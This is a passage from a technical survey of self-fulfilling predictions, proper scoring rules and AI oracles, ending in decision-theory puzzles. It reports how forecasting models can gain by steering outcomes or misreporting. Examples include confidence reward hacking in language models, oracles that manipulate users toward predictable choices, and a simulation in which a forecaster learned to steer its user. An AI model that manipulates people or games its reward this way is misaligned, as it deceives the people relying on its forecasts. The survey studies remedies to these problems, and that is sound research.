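which is zero at p = 0.6 + 1/30, or about 0.633. The probability of A after that report is about 0.607, so the best-scoring report is too high by about 0.027.

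| Report | Probability of A | Squared error | Variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.0064 | 0.2436 | −0.2500 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | −0.2393 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.0064 | 0.2356 | −0.2420 |

Raising the report slightly above 0.6 reduces accuracy very little, because the square of a small error is tiny. But even a small increase makes A more likely and the choice more predictable. After a report of 0.6, the score is −0.16 if the choice is A and −0.36 if it is B, so anything that makes A more likely raises the expected score.

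The gain is very small here, but when the report has more influence on the choice, the best report can be badly wrong. In the earlier worked example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the best report under the quadratic score is 0, although the model then chooses A 20 percent of the time. That report has an expected score of −0.20, compared with −0.24 at the fixed point, 0.4. A report of 0 can't be the best under the logarithmic score, but the best report is still only about 0.18, and the model then chooses A about 29 percent of the time.

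### Why the best report is rarely a fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can rank an inconsistent prediction above a consistent one. For any such score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response map that has only that fixed point, but on which a different report scores higher. The map's Lipschitz constant is below one, so repeated prediction would converge to the fixed point.

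The proof starts from f(p) = p, where every report is accurate. A strictly proper score doesn't give all accurate reports the same expected value, so some other report scores higher than the chosen fixed point. Flattening the map very slightly leaves only the chosen fixed point accurate, but the other report is only a little wrong and still scores higher. For example, the only fixed point of f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p is 1/2, where the expected quadratic score is −0.25. A report of 1 leads to a probability of 0.95 and an expected score of −0.05.

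Such cases are also typical. Let g(p) be the forecaster's stake, meaning the score if A happens minus the score if it doesn't. The slope of the expected score is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. At a fixed point, only f′(p)g(p) remains. It is zero if the report has no influence at exactly that point, or if the forecaster has no stake, which for the two common scores happens only at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues consider smooth response maps drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, and show that such a coincidence has probability zero. The best report is then almost surely not a fixed point unless it gives some option a probability of exactly zero.

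They also limit how wrong the best report can be. For two options, the bound is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L|g(p)|/g′(p).

The Lipschitz constant L of f measures the report's influence. The slope g′(p) measures the penalty for misreporting, since a small error x lowers the expected score by about g′(p)x²/2. The error can therefore be large when the report is influential, the forecaster has a large stake or the penalty is weak. For the quadratic score, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the error is at most L|p − 1/2|. In the example with a best report of 0.633, this bound is 0.2 × 0.133, or 0.027, which is exactly the error. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22L.

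If L is below one, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most the bound divided by 1 − L. This becomes useless as L approaches one. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a map that rises from 0.024 with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays flat. Its only fixed point is 0.8. Under the quadratic score, however, the best report is 0, which is wrong by only 0.024 but as far from the fixed point as a report can be.

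### Scores that almost force consistency

With two options, a suitable score can make the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential score, which for a single reported probability we can write as

- e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if A happens,
- e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

If the stake is g(p) = e^(Kp), then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K for every report, so the error is at most L/K. When L is 0.2, setting K to 20 keeps the error to at most 0.01. In the example with a fixed point of 0.6, this lowers the best report from 0.633 to 0.6125, and the resulting probability is 0.6025.

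The drawback is that the score penalizes the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 20, the penalty for misreporting by one percentage point is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained on such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that guarantees a small error has this defect. For a fixed L, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

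The exponential score also favors A. If there are several fixed points, the score is highest near the one that makes A most likely. Reversing the roles of the options makes it favor B. Whoever designs the score therefore chooses between outcomes, perhaps unintentionally.

With three or more options, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, however uneven its stakes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the smallest error any score can guarantee is at least proportional to L when L is small. Halving a forecaster's influence can therefore halve this unavoidable error but not eliminate it.

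### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five options under the quadratic score to see how wrong the best reports typically are. They built each response map by drawing five probability distributions at random, one for each option. If the forecaster is certain of an option, the outcome follows that option's distribution. Any other report leads to a weighted average of the five. They drew 1,000 maps and stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

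The mean error of the best report was 0.100, and its mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving about seven percentage points from one option to another would produce an error of 0.100. The medians were lower, at 0.076 and 0.092, because a minority of maps produced very inaccurate reports.

The amount of influence explained only part of the variation in error, with a correlation of 0.31. The position of the fixed point had a stronger but less reliable effect. The general bound was far too high in most runs, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. These figures suggest the problem is more than a mathematical curiosity, but they depend on how the researchers drew the maps, so they can't show how wrong a real forecaster would be.

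With two options and a straight-line map, more influence can mean smaller errors. Under the quadratic score, the worst error grows with the slope until it reaches 0.25 at a slope of 0.5, then shrinks. At steeper slopes, the best report is 0 or 1, and the map is close enough to f(p) = p that this report is nearly true.

### Objectives that lead to fixed points

A forecaster has no reason to misreport if it treats the outcome's probability as fixed while it chooses its report. Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, describe this as placing a stop-gradient in front of f(p). In machine learning, a stop-gradient tells the training program to use a quantity's current value but to ignore how it would change. The slope of the expected score then loses the term f′(p)g(p) and becomes

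g′(p)(f(p) − p).

For the usual strictly proper scores, g′(p) is positive, so this is zero exactly when f(p) = p. In the example with a fixed point of 0.6, the forecaster no longer gains by moving to 0.633. In performative prediction terms, the objective leads to stable reports instead of optimal ones.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the result as a game. One player chooses p to score well against a belief q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium exactly when p is a fixed point and q equals p. The two players could be parts of a single AI system, where one makes predictions and the other updates its beliefs about the world.

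**Repeated risk minimization**, the repeated retraining described earlier, replaces p with f(p) at each step under any strictly proper score. It therefore converges when repeated prediction does. For example, it converges from any starting point if L is below one.

**Gradient ascent with a stop-gradient** takes small steps in the direction of g′(p)(f(p) − p). Under the quadratic score, this is the earlier averaging rule that stopped the cycles. It converges to any fixed point where the slope of f is below 1, provided it starts nearby and the steps are small enough.

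Developers don't need to know f to use gradient ascent. They can record one choice after each report and adjust the report toward that choice, which on average moves it in the right direction. But if they try many reports and reinforce those that earned high scores, the comparison includes each report's effect on the choice. This brings back the incentive to make the choice predictable, and in the example it leads to 0.633. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, work this way, so using them to train a model to write self-predictions can reward the wrong report.

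**No-regret learning** compares each report with the one that would have had the best expected score under the probabilities that followed it. Under the quadratic score, the expected regret in a round is (p − f(p))². If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average error goes to zero, although the reports may keep moving between fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson prove this for other strictly proper scores too, assuming that f is continuous and the scores don't vary too much. This standard is stricter than the earlier one that allowed a stable mixture of models, which compared the reports only with a single fixed alternative. The threshold agent can't meet the no-regret standard because each of its reports is wrong by at least 0.5.

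**A market of small traders** reduces the incentive because each trader has little influence on the forecast. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader reports a probability and is scored on it, and the market's forecast is the average of the reports, weighted by capital. If a trader holds a share w of the capital, its error is at most w times the earlier bound. If 100 equal traders replaced the single forecaster in our example, each would report about 0.6003 in equilibrium instead of 0.633. This assumes that all the traders know the response map, none of them is large, and the market reaches an equilibrium. If one trader is large, the market's forecast can be wrong even when the small traders report accurately.

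None of these methods favors the better of two fixed points. Accurate reports all have zero error, and their scores differ only because the choice is more predictable at some fixed points than at others. Methods that hold the outcome constant don't account for this difference, so their result depends on where they start. Accounting for it wouldn't help either, because a predictable outcome isn't necessarily good. In the bank-run example, the quadratic score is highest at a forecast of 1, which makes the probability of a run about 0.95.

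A stop-gradient can also fail in practice. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that an AI trained on historical data might never learn to steer outcomes, because its predictions can't change the past. But if developers compare several training methods and keep the one with the best total score, they may select one that teaches the AI to steer outcomes. A model may also pursue a different objective in new situations than it did in training.

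### Rewarding a model for predicting itself

An agent that predicts its own choice may also be able to score well by changing how it chooses. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies a worker who predicts when she will take a photograph, then decides what to do once she knows the weather. The weather is sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1.

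| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her of working in the daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to her of working at night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

She also receives a strictly proper score for her prediction. If the maximum score is 5, she does best to predict daytime work with probability 0.9 and to work at night only when it rains. She loses nothing by working in the daytime when it is cloudy, since she is indifferent then. If the maximum is 10, she does best to predict daytime work with certainty and to work in the daytime even when it rains, giving up 8 on rainy days to be predictable.

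Oka and colleagues prove that the worker's best prediction always matches her later behavior, and that only strictly proper scores guarantee this. Their result is compatible with that of Oesterheld and colleagues because the worker controls her actions. She gets the best score by honestly reporting whatever she plans to do. She can also make her choice more predictable and still report it accurately, while a forecaster with a fixed response map can make the choice more predictable only by misreporting.

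Her prediction is consistent, but the score has changed her behavior. Oka and colleagues also show that she can always do as well as possible without randomizing. Honest reports score lower when the choice is a coin toss than when it is certain, so an agent that should randomize, such as a player of matching pennies, loses some of its score if it does. If the score counts for enough, the agent will give up randomizing, even though that is the better strategy.

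Neural networks can become more predictable when they learn to predict themselves. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) describes classification networks trained to predict their own internal states as an additional task. The networks became less complex in every case, and the reduction was usually larger when the additional task had greater weight. They predicted internal states, not choices, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-prediction in language models.

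Language models face a closer version of the problem when developers reward them for stating how confident they are in their answers. A model can get a perfect quadratic score by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise on practical datasets.

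Adding a reward for correct answers can stop a model from deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Suppose a model with confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −kc² for a wrong one. If its best answer is correct with probability p and it reports c = p, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is −0.12, so the model does better to give a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. If k is at most 1, the model always does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses k = 1.

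This remedy doesn't carry over to choices that should be random. For a factual question, developers want the model to be both correct and certain, so the two rewards can encourage the same behavior. In matching pennies, neither side of the coin is correct, and certainty makes the player easy to beat.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, used a training method that can update a model's reports without including its behavior in the objective. They trained a language model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, but told it the biases of only 50. They then asked it for the biases of 40 other coins and scored each answer by its logarithmic score on the model's own flips. The training adjusted only the model's answers about bias.

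Before this training, R² between the stated and actual frequencies was −0.23, which is worse than stating the average actual frequency for every coin. Afterward it was 0.65, and 0.64 on ten other coins left out of the training. If the training had also rewarded the flips, the model could have scored best by making every coin land on the same side each time.

Leaving the choice out of the objective works here because the model reports the bias and flips the coin in separate contexts. When both happen in the same context, a report can still score higher by making the next choice more predictable. Developers could remove this incentive by scoring each report against a choice the model made after a different report.

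*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers another solution, which is to estimate the squared error without the variance. This requires at least two outcomes after the same report. With exactly two, y₁ and y₂, the method amounts to a penalty of

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

If the outcomes are independent, the average penalty is (f(p) − p)², which is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere. An agent that reports 1/2 and tosses a fair coin now does as well as one that always picks A and reports 1. A bank can't repeat the same day to get a second outcome, but an experimenter can easily run a language model twice from the same context. The two runs need separate random numbers, because if they always gave the same choice, the penalty would be (y − p)² again, which rewards predictability.

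The penalty is noisy, so training with it may take many runs. After a report of 1/2, it is 0.25 when the choices match and −0.25 when they differ, even if the report is right. Its average is zero at every fixed point, so it doesn't favor one over another. If an agent carries out whatever probability it reports, every report is a fixed point, and developers who care which one it adopts have to reward that separately.

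## Self-fulfilling predictions by AI oracles, and ways to prevent them

An oracle AI only answers questions or makes forecasts. This restriction is meant to keep a powerful system from acting on the world directly, but people act on its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that judging an oracle by its accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make events more predictable.

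LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true. This is a weaker condition than being a fixed point. In the earlier worked example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a higher report always makes A more likely, but only a report of 0.4 is accurate. An oracle can therefore make an event more likely by predicting it and still report the wrong probability.

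*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its warnings to prevent them. A warning that works makes the forecast false, so the oracle loses accuracy if developers score it after people have reacted. Influential market forecasts may also make themselves false, a possibility that Levmore (2026) examines in *Capital Markets and Oracles*.

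### How far a forecast can move the outcome

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. His example, in *Predicting perverse donors*, is a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. The donor asks the recipient to predict the gift, then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves the recipient with nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

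The example depends on a donor who follows the prediction almost exactly. Suppose the donor moves only nine tenths of the way from £1,000,000 to the predicted amount, then subtracts £1. The self-confirming prediction is now £999,990. In general, let u be the outcome without a forecast. If the Lipschitz constant L of the response map f is below one, the fixed point p* satisfies

|p* − u| ≤ |f(u) − u|/(1 − L).

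In the worked example, u is 0.6 and f(u) is 0.5, so the fixed point is at most 0.2 from u. The fixed point is 0.4, which is exactly that far. For the perverse donor, L is one, so only the range of possible gifts limits the damage.

Armstrong accepts that real donors rarely behave like this. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may close it, which makes the forecast true. If the AI predicts ten million dollars, the owner may stake everything on the one project that could earn that much. These responses are too steep for the bound to apply. Armstrong doubts that a simple predictor would suddenly produce a highly manipulative forecast, but he fears that an AI could learn to do so gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that happen to be self-fulfilling.

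### What training selects

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a general forecasting machine and the people who argue over what its training will produce. An intern expects the machine to have to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs toward what has already happened. Unlike reinforcement learning, this training doesn't search for outputs that would earn a better score, so the forecasts might settle on a fixed point, cycle or wander.

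An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expected. If strategies inside the machine compete this way, training could reward those that make the world harder for their rivals to predict. Demski was very uncertain about all this and didn't intend any of the characters to be right.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell argues that a predictor won't look for fixed points by default. He imagines a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realizes that publishing this opinion would lower the price, and looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. Checking the effect of publication is an extra step, and a program that treats data about itself like any other data has no reason to take it.

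Lukas Finnveden replied that this depends on where the training data come from. Forecasts can't change past events, but if developers let the machine forecast the future and score it on what follows, training can favor versions that find fixed points. Maxwell agreed that rewarding the machine for correct forecasts, as in reinforcement learning, could have this effect, but said he had been thinking of supervised learning. The developers might not notice the difference, since they compare forecasts with outcomes in both cases.

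Evan Hubinger objected that a machine with data about itself would come to recognize itself anyway. Training tends to favor simple models, and a model that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor is simpler than one that stores the information twice. Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically recognize its own machinery as a thing in the world, just as people aren't born knowing how brains work.

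A commenter called Bunthut showed that a crude self-model could be enough to steer an oracle towards particular self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on your desk", which is the machine itself, always makes the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would discourage them from protecting the records and lead them to buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips. The machine therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, which makes that probability the correct answer. It gives that answer, which makes its belief about the box true.

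Maxwell awarded Bunthut a prize for this argument. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he then described other ways to reach a fixed point without self-awareness, besides the repeated questioning described earlier. In one, the machine believes that some predictor, perhaps another machine, is always right. It drafts a story of the future that includes that predictor's forecast, and revises the forecast and the events until they agree. Maxwell later added that this might not happen, because a revision that makes one part of the story more plausible may make another less so.

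In another, the machine simulates itself making the forecast, and each simulation runs a further one until one runs out of computing power and crashes. The simulation just above the crash predicts a world with no forecast, the one above it predicts how people react to that prediction, and so on. Each layer applies the response map once, so the predictions converge, cycle or diverge under the same conditions as in repeated prediction.

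### Kosoy's example

Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Maxwell, gave a simple model in which learning alone favors one prediction. The machine predicts A or B by drawing at random from its current beliefs. Predictions of A come true 99 percent of the time, and predictions of B always come true. If the machine predicts B with frequency b, B occurs after all of those predictions and after 1 percent of the others, so its frequency is

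b + 0.01(1 − b).

This is greater than b unless b is 1. The machine's model treats its predictions as having no influence, so the machine raises its estimate of how common B is and predicts B more often. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian learner will end up always predicting B if it initially assigns some probability to every range of frequencies.

The drift can be extremely slow. If developers retrained the machine on a large new batch of outcomes each round and discarded the old ones, the share of A predictions would halve in 69 rounds. But Kosoy's learner gives all past outcomes equal weight, so each new one has less effect. After n predictions, the average share of A is roughly proportional to n^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 10^30 times as many predictions. If the learner initially considered every frequency equally likely, then after a million rounds it would still predict A about 44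 percent of the time on average. Chance results in the first few rounds would affect its predictions far more than the drift.

This kind of learning also does not maximize accuracy. If predictions of B failed 2 percent of the time, always predicting A would be the most accurate strategy, but the drift would stop when A made up two thirds of the predictions.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

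Maxwell's suggested remedy was to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already designed a counterfactual oracle that rewards answers to this question:

1. Users ask the oracle about a quantity F, and it gives an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
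3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before users read its answer.

The best answer is E(F | erasure), the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change this value by choosing a different answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the world where people read the answer has no effect on the reward.

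Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The error fell to zero only on unread forecasts. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 once investors read the forecast. The self-consistent forecast would be 10.5.

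A warning can be useful even if it becomes wrong because people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. No forecast for these patients is accurate, because a forecast above 70 percent leads to a death rate of 20 percent and any other forecast leads to 90 percent. If these patients get no extra care when nobody reads the forecast, a counterfactual oracle predicts 90 percent. Doctors who read this forecast give extra care, which makes it wrong and saves most of the patients.

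However, the hospital has to leave some forecasts unread to train the oracle. For every ten such patients whose forecasts it erases, about seven more die. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids these deaths because erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. The oracle's answer can then be only as accurate as that model's predictions of what would happen without forecasts.

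The counterfactual design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased episodes, so users must ask many questions for each training example it gets. Users must also be able to check an answer they haven't read. For example, if they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment even after an erasure. After an erasure, they also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If several organizations run oracles with independent erasures, each oracle may learn from outcomes that the others' answers have influenced.

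Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure selects an episode for training. If the selection is unpredictable, the oracle can't behave well only in the episodes that are scored. But training may still produce a model whose aim differs from the one developers intended, such as a model that tries to change the recorded outcome to match its answer.

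Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits how much it can manipulate its readers, but even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names a stock that it predicts will rise, for example, investors may buy the stock and raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this oracle for questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

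### Separate forecasts for each response

A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij study such forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their method requires a separating variable, which carries all of the forecast's influence on the outcome. If A is that variable and Y is the outcome, then

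P(Y | A, forecast) = P(Y | A).

In the hospital, A is the decision about extra care. The correct forecast is a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it, whatever the hospital decides. So a correct forecast exists even though no single number was accurate. But this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the care decision. If a frightening forecast also made the patient give up, the chance of dying would depend on the forecast even with the care decision fixed. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

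Scoring can also reward a false forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the patient gets extra care, and the expected quadratic score is −0.16. If it reports a 95 percent chance of dying with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected score rises to −0.09 because whether the patient dies is easier to predict without extra care. The forecast for the option the hospital chose is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested because the patient doesn't get the extra care.

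In other cases, a forecaster can gain even by misreporting the option that gets tested. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance under one condition and is certain under another. The second condition arises only if the forecaster gives that outcome a probability of 0.9. An honest forecaster scores −0.25, but one that reports 0.9 scores −0.01. Boeken and colleagues use such a case to prove that no ordinary score that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones can reward correct forecasts in every situation, even with a separating variable.

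They give two solutions, which each require more than an ordinary score:

- **Reward the result of the decision.** If the hospital chooses the option with the better forecast and pays the forecaster when a patient survives, the expected payment is 0.8 for an honest report and 0.1 for the false one. This doesn't require the probabilities to be exact, so the hospital can add a strictly proper score small enough not to outweigh the 0.7 difference between the options. The hospital must know a lower limit for that difference and be able to say how much it values each outcome.
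- **Estimate the error alone.** The hospital can use the earlier penalty based on two outcomes after the same report. It needs two such outcomes for each option that occurs, and it still can't check the forecast for an option it never takes.

Another method is to choose among all the options at random and give more weight to the outcomes of rarely chosen ones. This tests every forecast, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care it knows is effective.

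### Competition between forecasters

Hudson removes the gain from steering by having two or more forecasters compete. With two, each receives its own proper score minus the other's. If one steers the hospital toward a more predictable option, both scores rise equally, so the difference stays the same. The hospital considers only the most favorable forecast for each option, then chooses the option with the best of these forecasts.

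Suppose one forecaster falsely reports a 95 percent chance of dying with extra care while the other truthfully reports 20 percent. The hospital uses the second figure and gives the care, so the first forecaster loses 0.75², or about 0.56. If both had reported 95 percent, either could have gained about 0.56 by reporting 20 percent instead. A forecaster who makes a bad option look good also loses, because the hospital chooses that option and the error shows in the outcome.

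Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes its preferred option and the forecasts for that option are accurate. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this kind can guarantee this result, so developers are unlikely to choose one by accident. The decision-maker doesn't have to put a value on each outcome, but the theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts for the other options can still be wrong unless the decision-maker sometimes tries those options.

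Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. The training let the forecasting model benefit from its influence on the user's choice.

Without competition, the model became most accurate about the actions the user took, because it steered the user toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user did better. This worked whether the model competed against an exact copy of itself or a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

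In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions reduced this behavior faster and further than training that only removed the incentive. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the incentive. This is expected because a model and its exact copy always get equal scores, so neither gains by changing the user's choice, as with the stop-gradient described earlier. The results are good evidence that the mechanism can work in training, but the simulation was small and gave the forecasters little opportunity for more complicated deception.

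### Applying the remedies to self-prediction

The simplest remedy is separate-context self-prediction, in which developers ask a separate instance of the model to predict the choice and withhold the prediction from the instance that chooses. The prediction may become wrong if the choosing instance sees it, as 0.6 did in the worked example. A withheld prediction can still be wrong if the separate instance assumes the wrong context for the choice. Even the order of the options mattered in Foster's tests, so the separate instance needs the choosing instance's exact prompt, including any instructions and earlier choices.

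Developers could also use the counterfactual design, scoring a report against a choice made with the report blanked out. This is much easier with a language model than in a hospital, because they can run the same context twice, once with the report and once without it. In the worked example, the question alone lowers the probability of A to 0.55, so training would reward a report of 0.55. That report would be wrong once the model could see it, since f(0.55) = 0.475. The model might also write a new prediction in its hidden reasoning after the first was blanked out. That prediction would act like Armstrong and O'Rourke's second oracle, and the score would include its influence.

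For a conditional forecast, the separating variable is the report that the choosing instance reads. A separate instance would estimate the probability that the choosing instance picks A after reading a report of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which amounts to predicting the whole response map. The developers could then find the fixed point, 0.4, and show the choosing instance only that number. Showing it all the estimates would change its context again, and the estimates might no longer apply.

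Competition could lead to the fixed point without anyone knowing the map. Suppose two instances report p₁ and p₂, and the choosing instance sees their average. Each reporting instance earns its quadratic score minus the other's. In the worked example, the first instance's expected reward is

−0.5p₁² + 0.4p₁ + 0.5p₂² − 0.4p₂,

which is highest at p₁ = 0.4 whatever the other instance reports. A single instance with the same quadratic score would do best to report 0. The calculation assumes that the response map is a straight line with a slope below one and that the choosing instance responds to the average as it would to its own report. If the two reporting instances were copies that always gave the same answer, both would earn zero for any report, so the training would have to treat the other report as fixed while adjusting each one.

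## Predictors and self-fulfilling beliefs in decision theory

Philosophers have long studied problems in which someone has already predicted an agent's choice and secretly acted on the prediction. Unlike people who read the forecasts of the oracles described so far, the agent never sees the prediction, but can guess it from their own leanings. The agent's belief about what they will choose can then change which option looks best.

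### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only A, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

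Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect after learning that they will do it. If Mary takes only A, it probably contains $10, so this choice is worth 0.9 × 10, or $9. If she takes both, A is probably empty, and the choice is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or $2. She should therefore take only A.

In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what the act can bring about, and Mary can't change what is already in the boxes. If c is her credence, or degree of belief, that A contains the $10, taking A alone is worth 10c and taking both is worth 10c + 1, so taking both is better by $1 for every c.

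A common objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Arntzenius replies that a predictor could also reward people who take only A after seeing that both boxes contain money. Causal and evidential theorists would both do badly in that game, but that hardly shows that it is rational to leave a visible dollar behind. He objects to evidential theory because Mary can foresee disagreeing with herself. If someone showed her the contents after she had registered her choice, she would wish she had taken both boxes, whatever she saw.

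If Mary follows causal decision theory, predicting her own choice doesn't make her reasoning unstable. As she grows more confident that she will take both boxes, she also grows more confident that A is empty, but taking both still looks better by $1. Her beliefs settle at near certainty that she will take both.

### Death in Damascus

In other problems, the agent can't settle on a choice so easily. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) retells an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

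Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Weeks in advance, Death makes a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be and writes that city in an appointment book. The man dies only if he is in the city the book lists. Going to Aleppo is therefore strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and staying in Damascus is strong evidence that it lists Damascus.

Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the trip to Aleppo costs 1. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. If he considers the book practically infallible, p is also his credence that Death will be there. The causal expected values are then

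- 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p for Aleppo,
- 10p for Damascus.

If p, his probability that he will leave for Aleppo, is 0.2, then Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 2, so he decides to leave. But once he is sure he will leave, p is 1, and Aleppo is worth −1 while Damascus is worth 10. If he changes his mind and becomes sure he will stay in Damascus, p is 0, and Aleppo is worth 9 while Damascus is worth 0. The two values are equal only when 9 − 10p = 10p, or p = 0.45, where each is 4.5.

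The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is certain they have chosen it. Neither going nor staying is ratifiable here. If the man always did whatever looked better, he would go when p was below 0.45 and stay when it was above, like the threshold agent described earlier.

Evidential decision theory avoids this instability. Going to Aleppo is worth −1, since the man expects to die there after paying for the trip, and staying is worth 0, so he should stay.

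Causal decision theory gives an unstable answer only if the predictor is good enough. Suppose Death's book is right with probability r, whichever city the man chooses. The man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p),

and the two cities are equally good when this is 0.45. With r = 0.9, that happens at p = 0.4375. If r is below 0.55, however, the credence is above 0.45 for every p, so Damascus always looks better. The man can then stay without any second thoughts. A higher travel cost would make staying stable against even better predictors.

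### Skyrms's deliberation dynamics

The man's beliefs swing back and forth because he becomes certain of an act as soon as it looks better. In the theory of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed in the 1980s, agents instead adjust their credences gradually. At each step, the agent evaluates the options using their current beliefs, becomes somewhat more confident of choosing the ones that look better, and updates their other beliefs to match.

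Skyrms requires the adjustment to "seek the good". The agent compares each act with the status quo, which is the average value of the acts weighted by the agent's current credences. For the man in Damascus, it is

p(9 − 10p) + (1 − p)10p = 19p − 20p².

A rule seeks the good if it raises the credence only of acts that are better than the status quo, and also raises the total credence of all such acts. Many rules meet this condition. One that Skyrms uses comes from the map with which John Nash proved that games have equilibria. With two acts, it is

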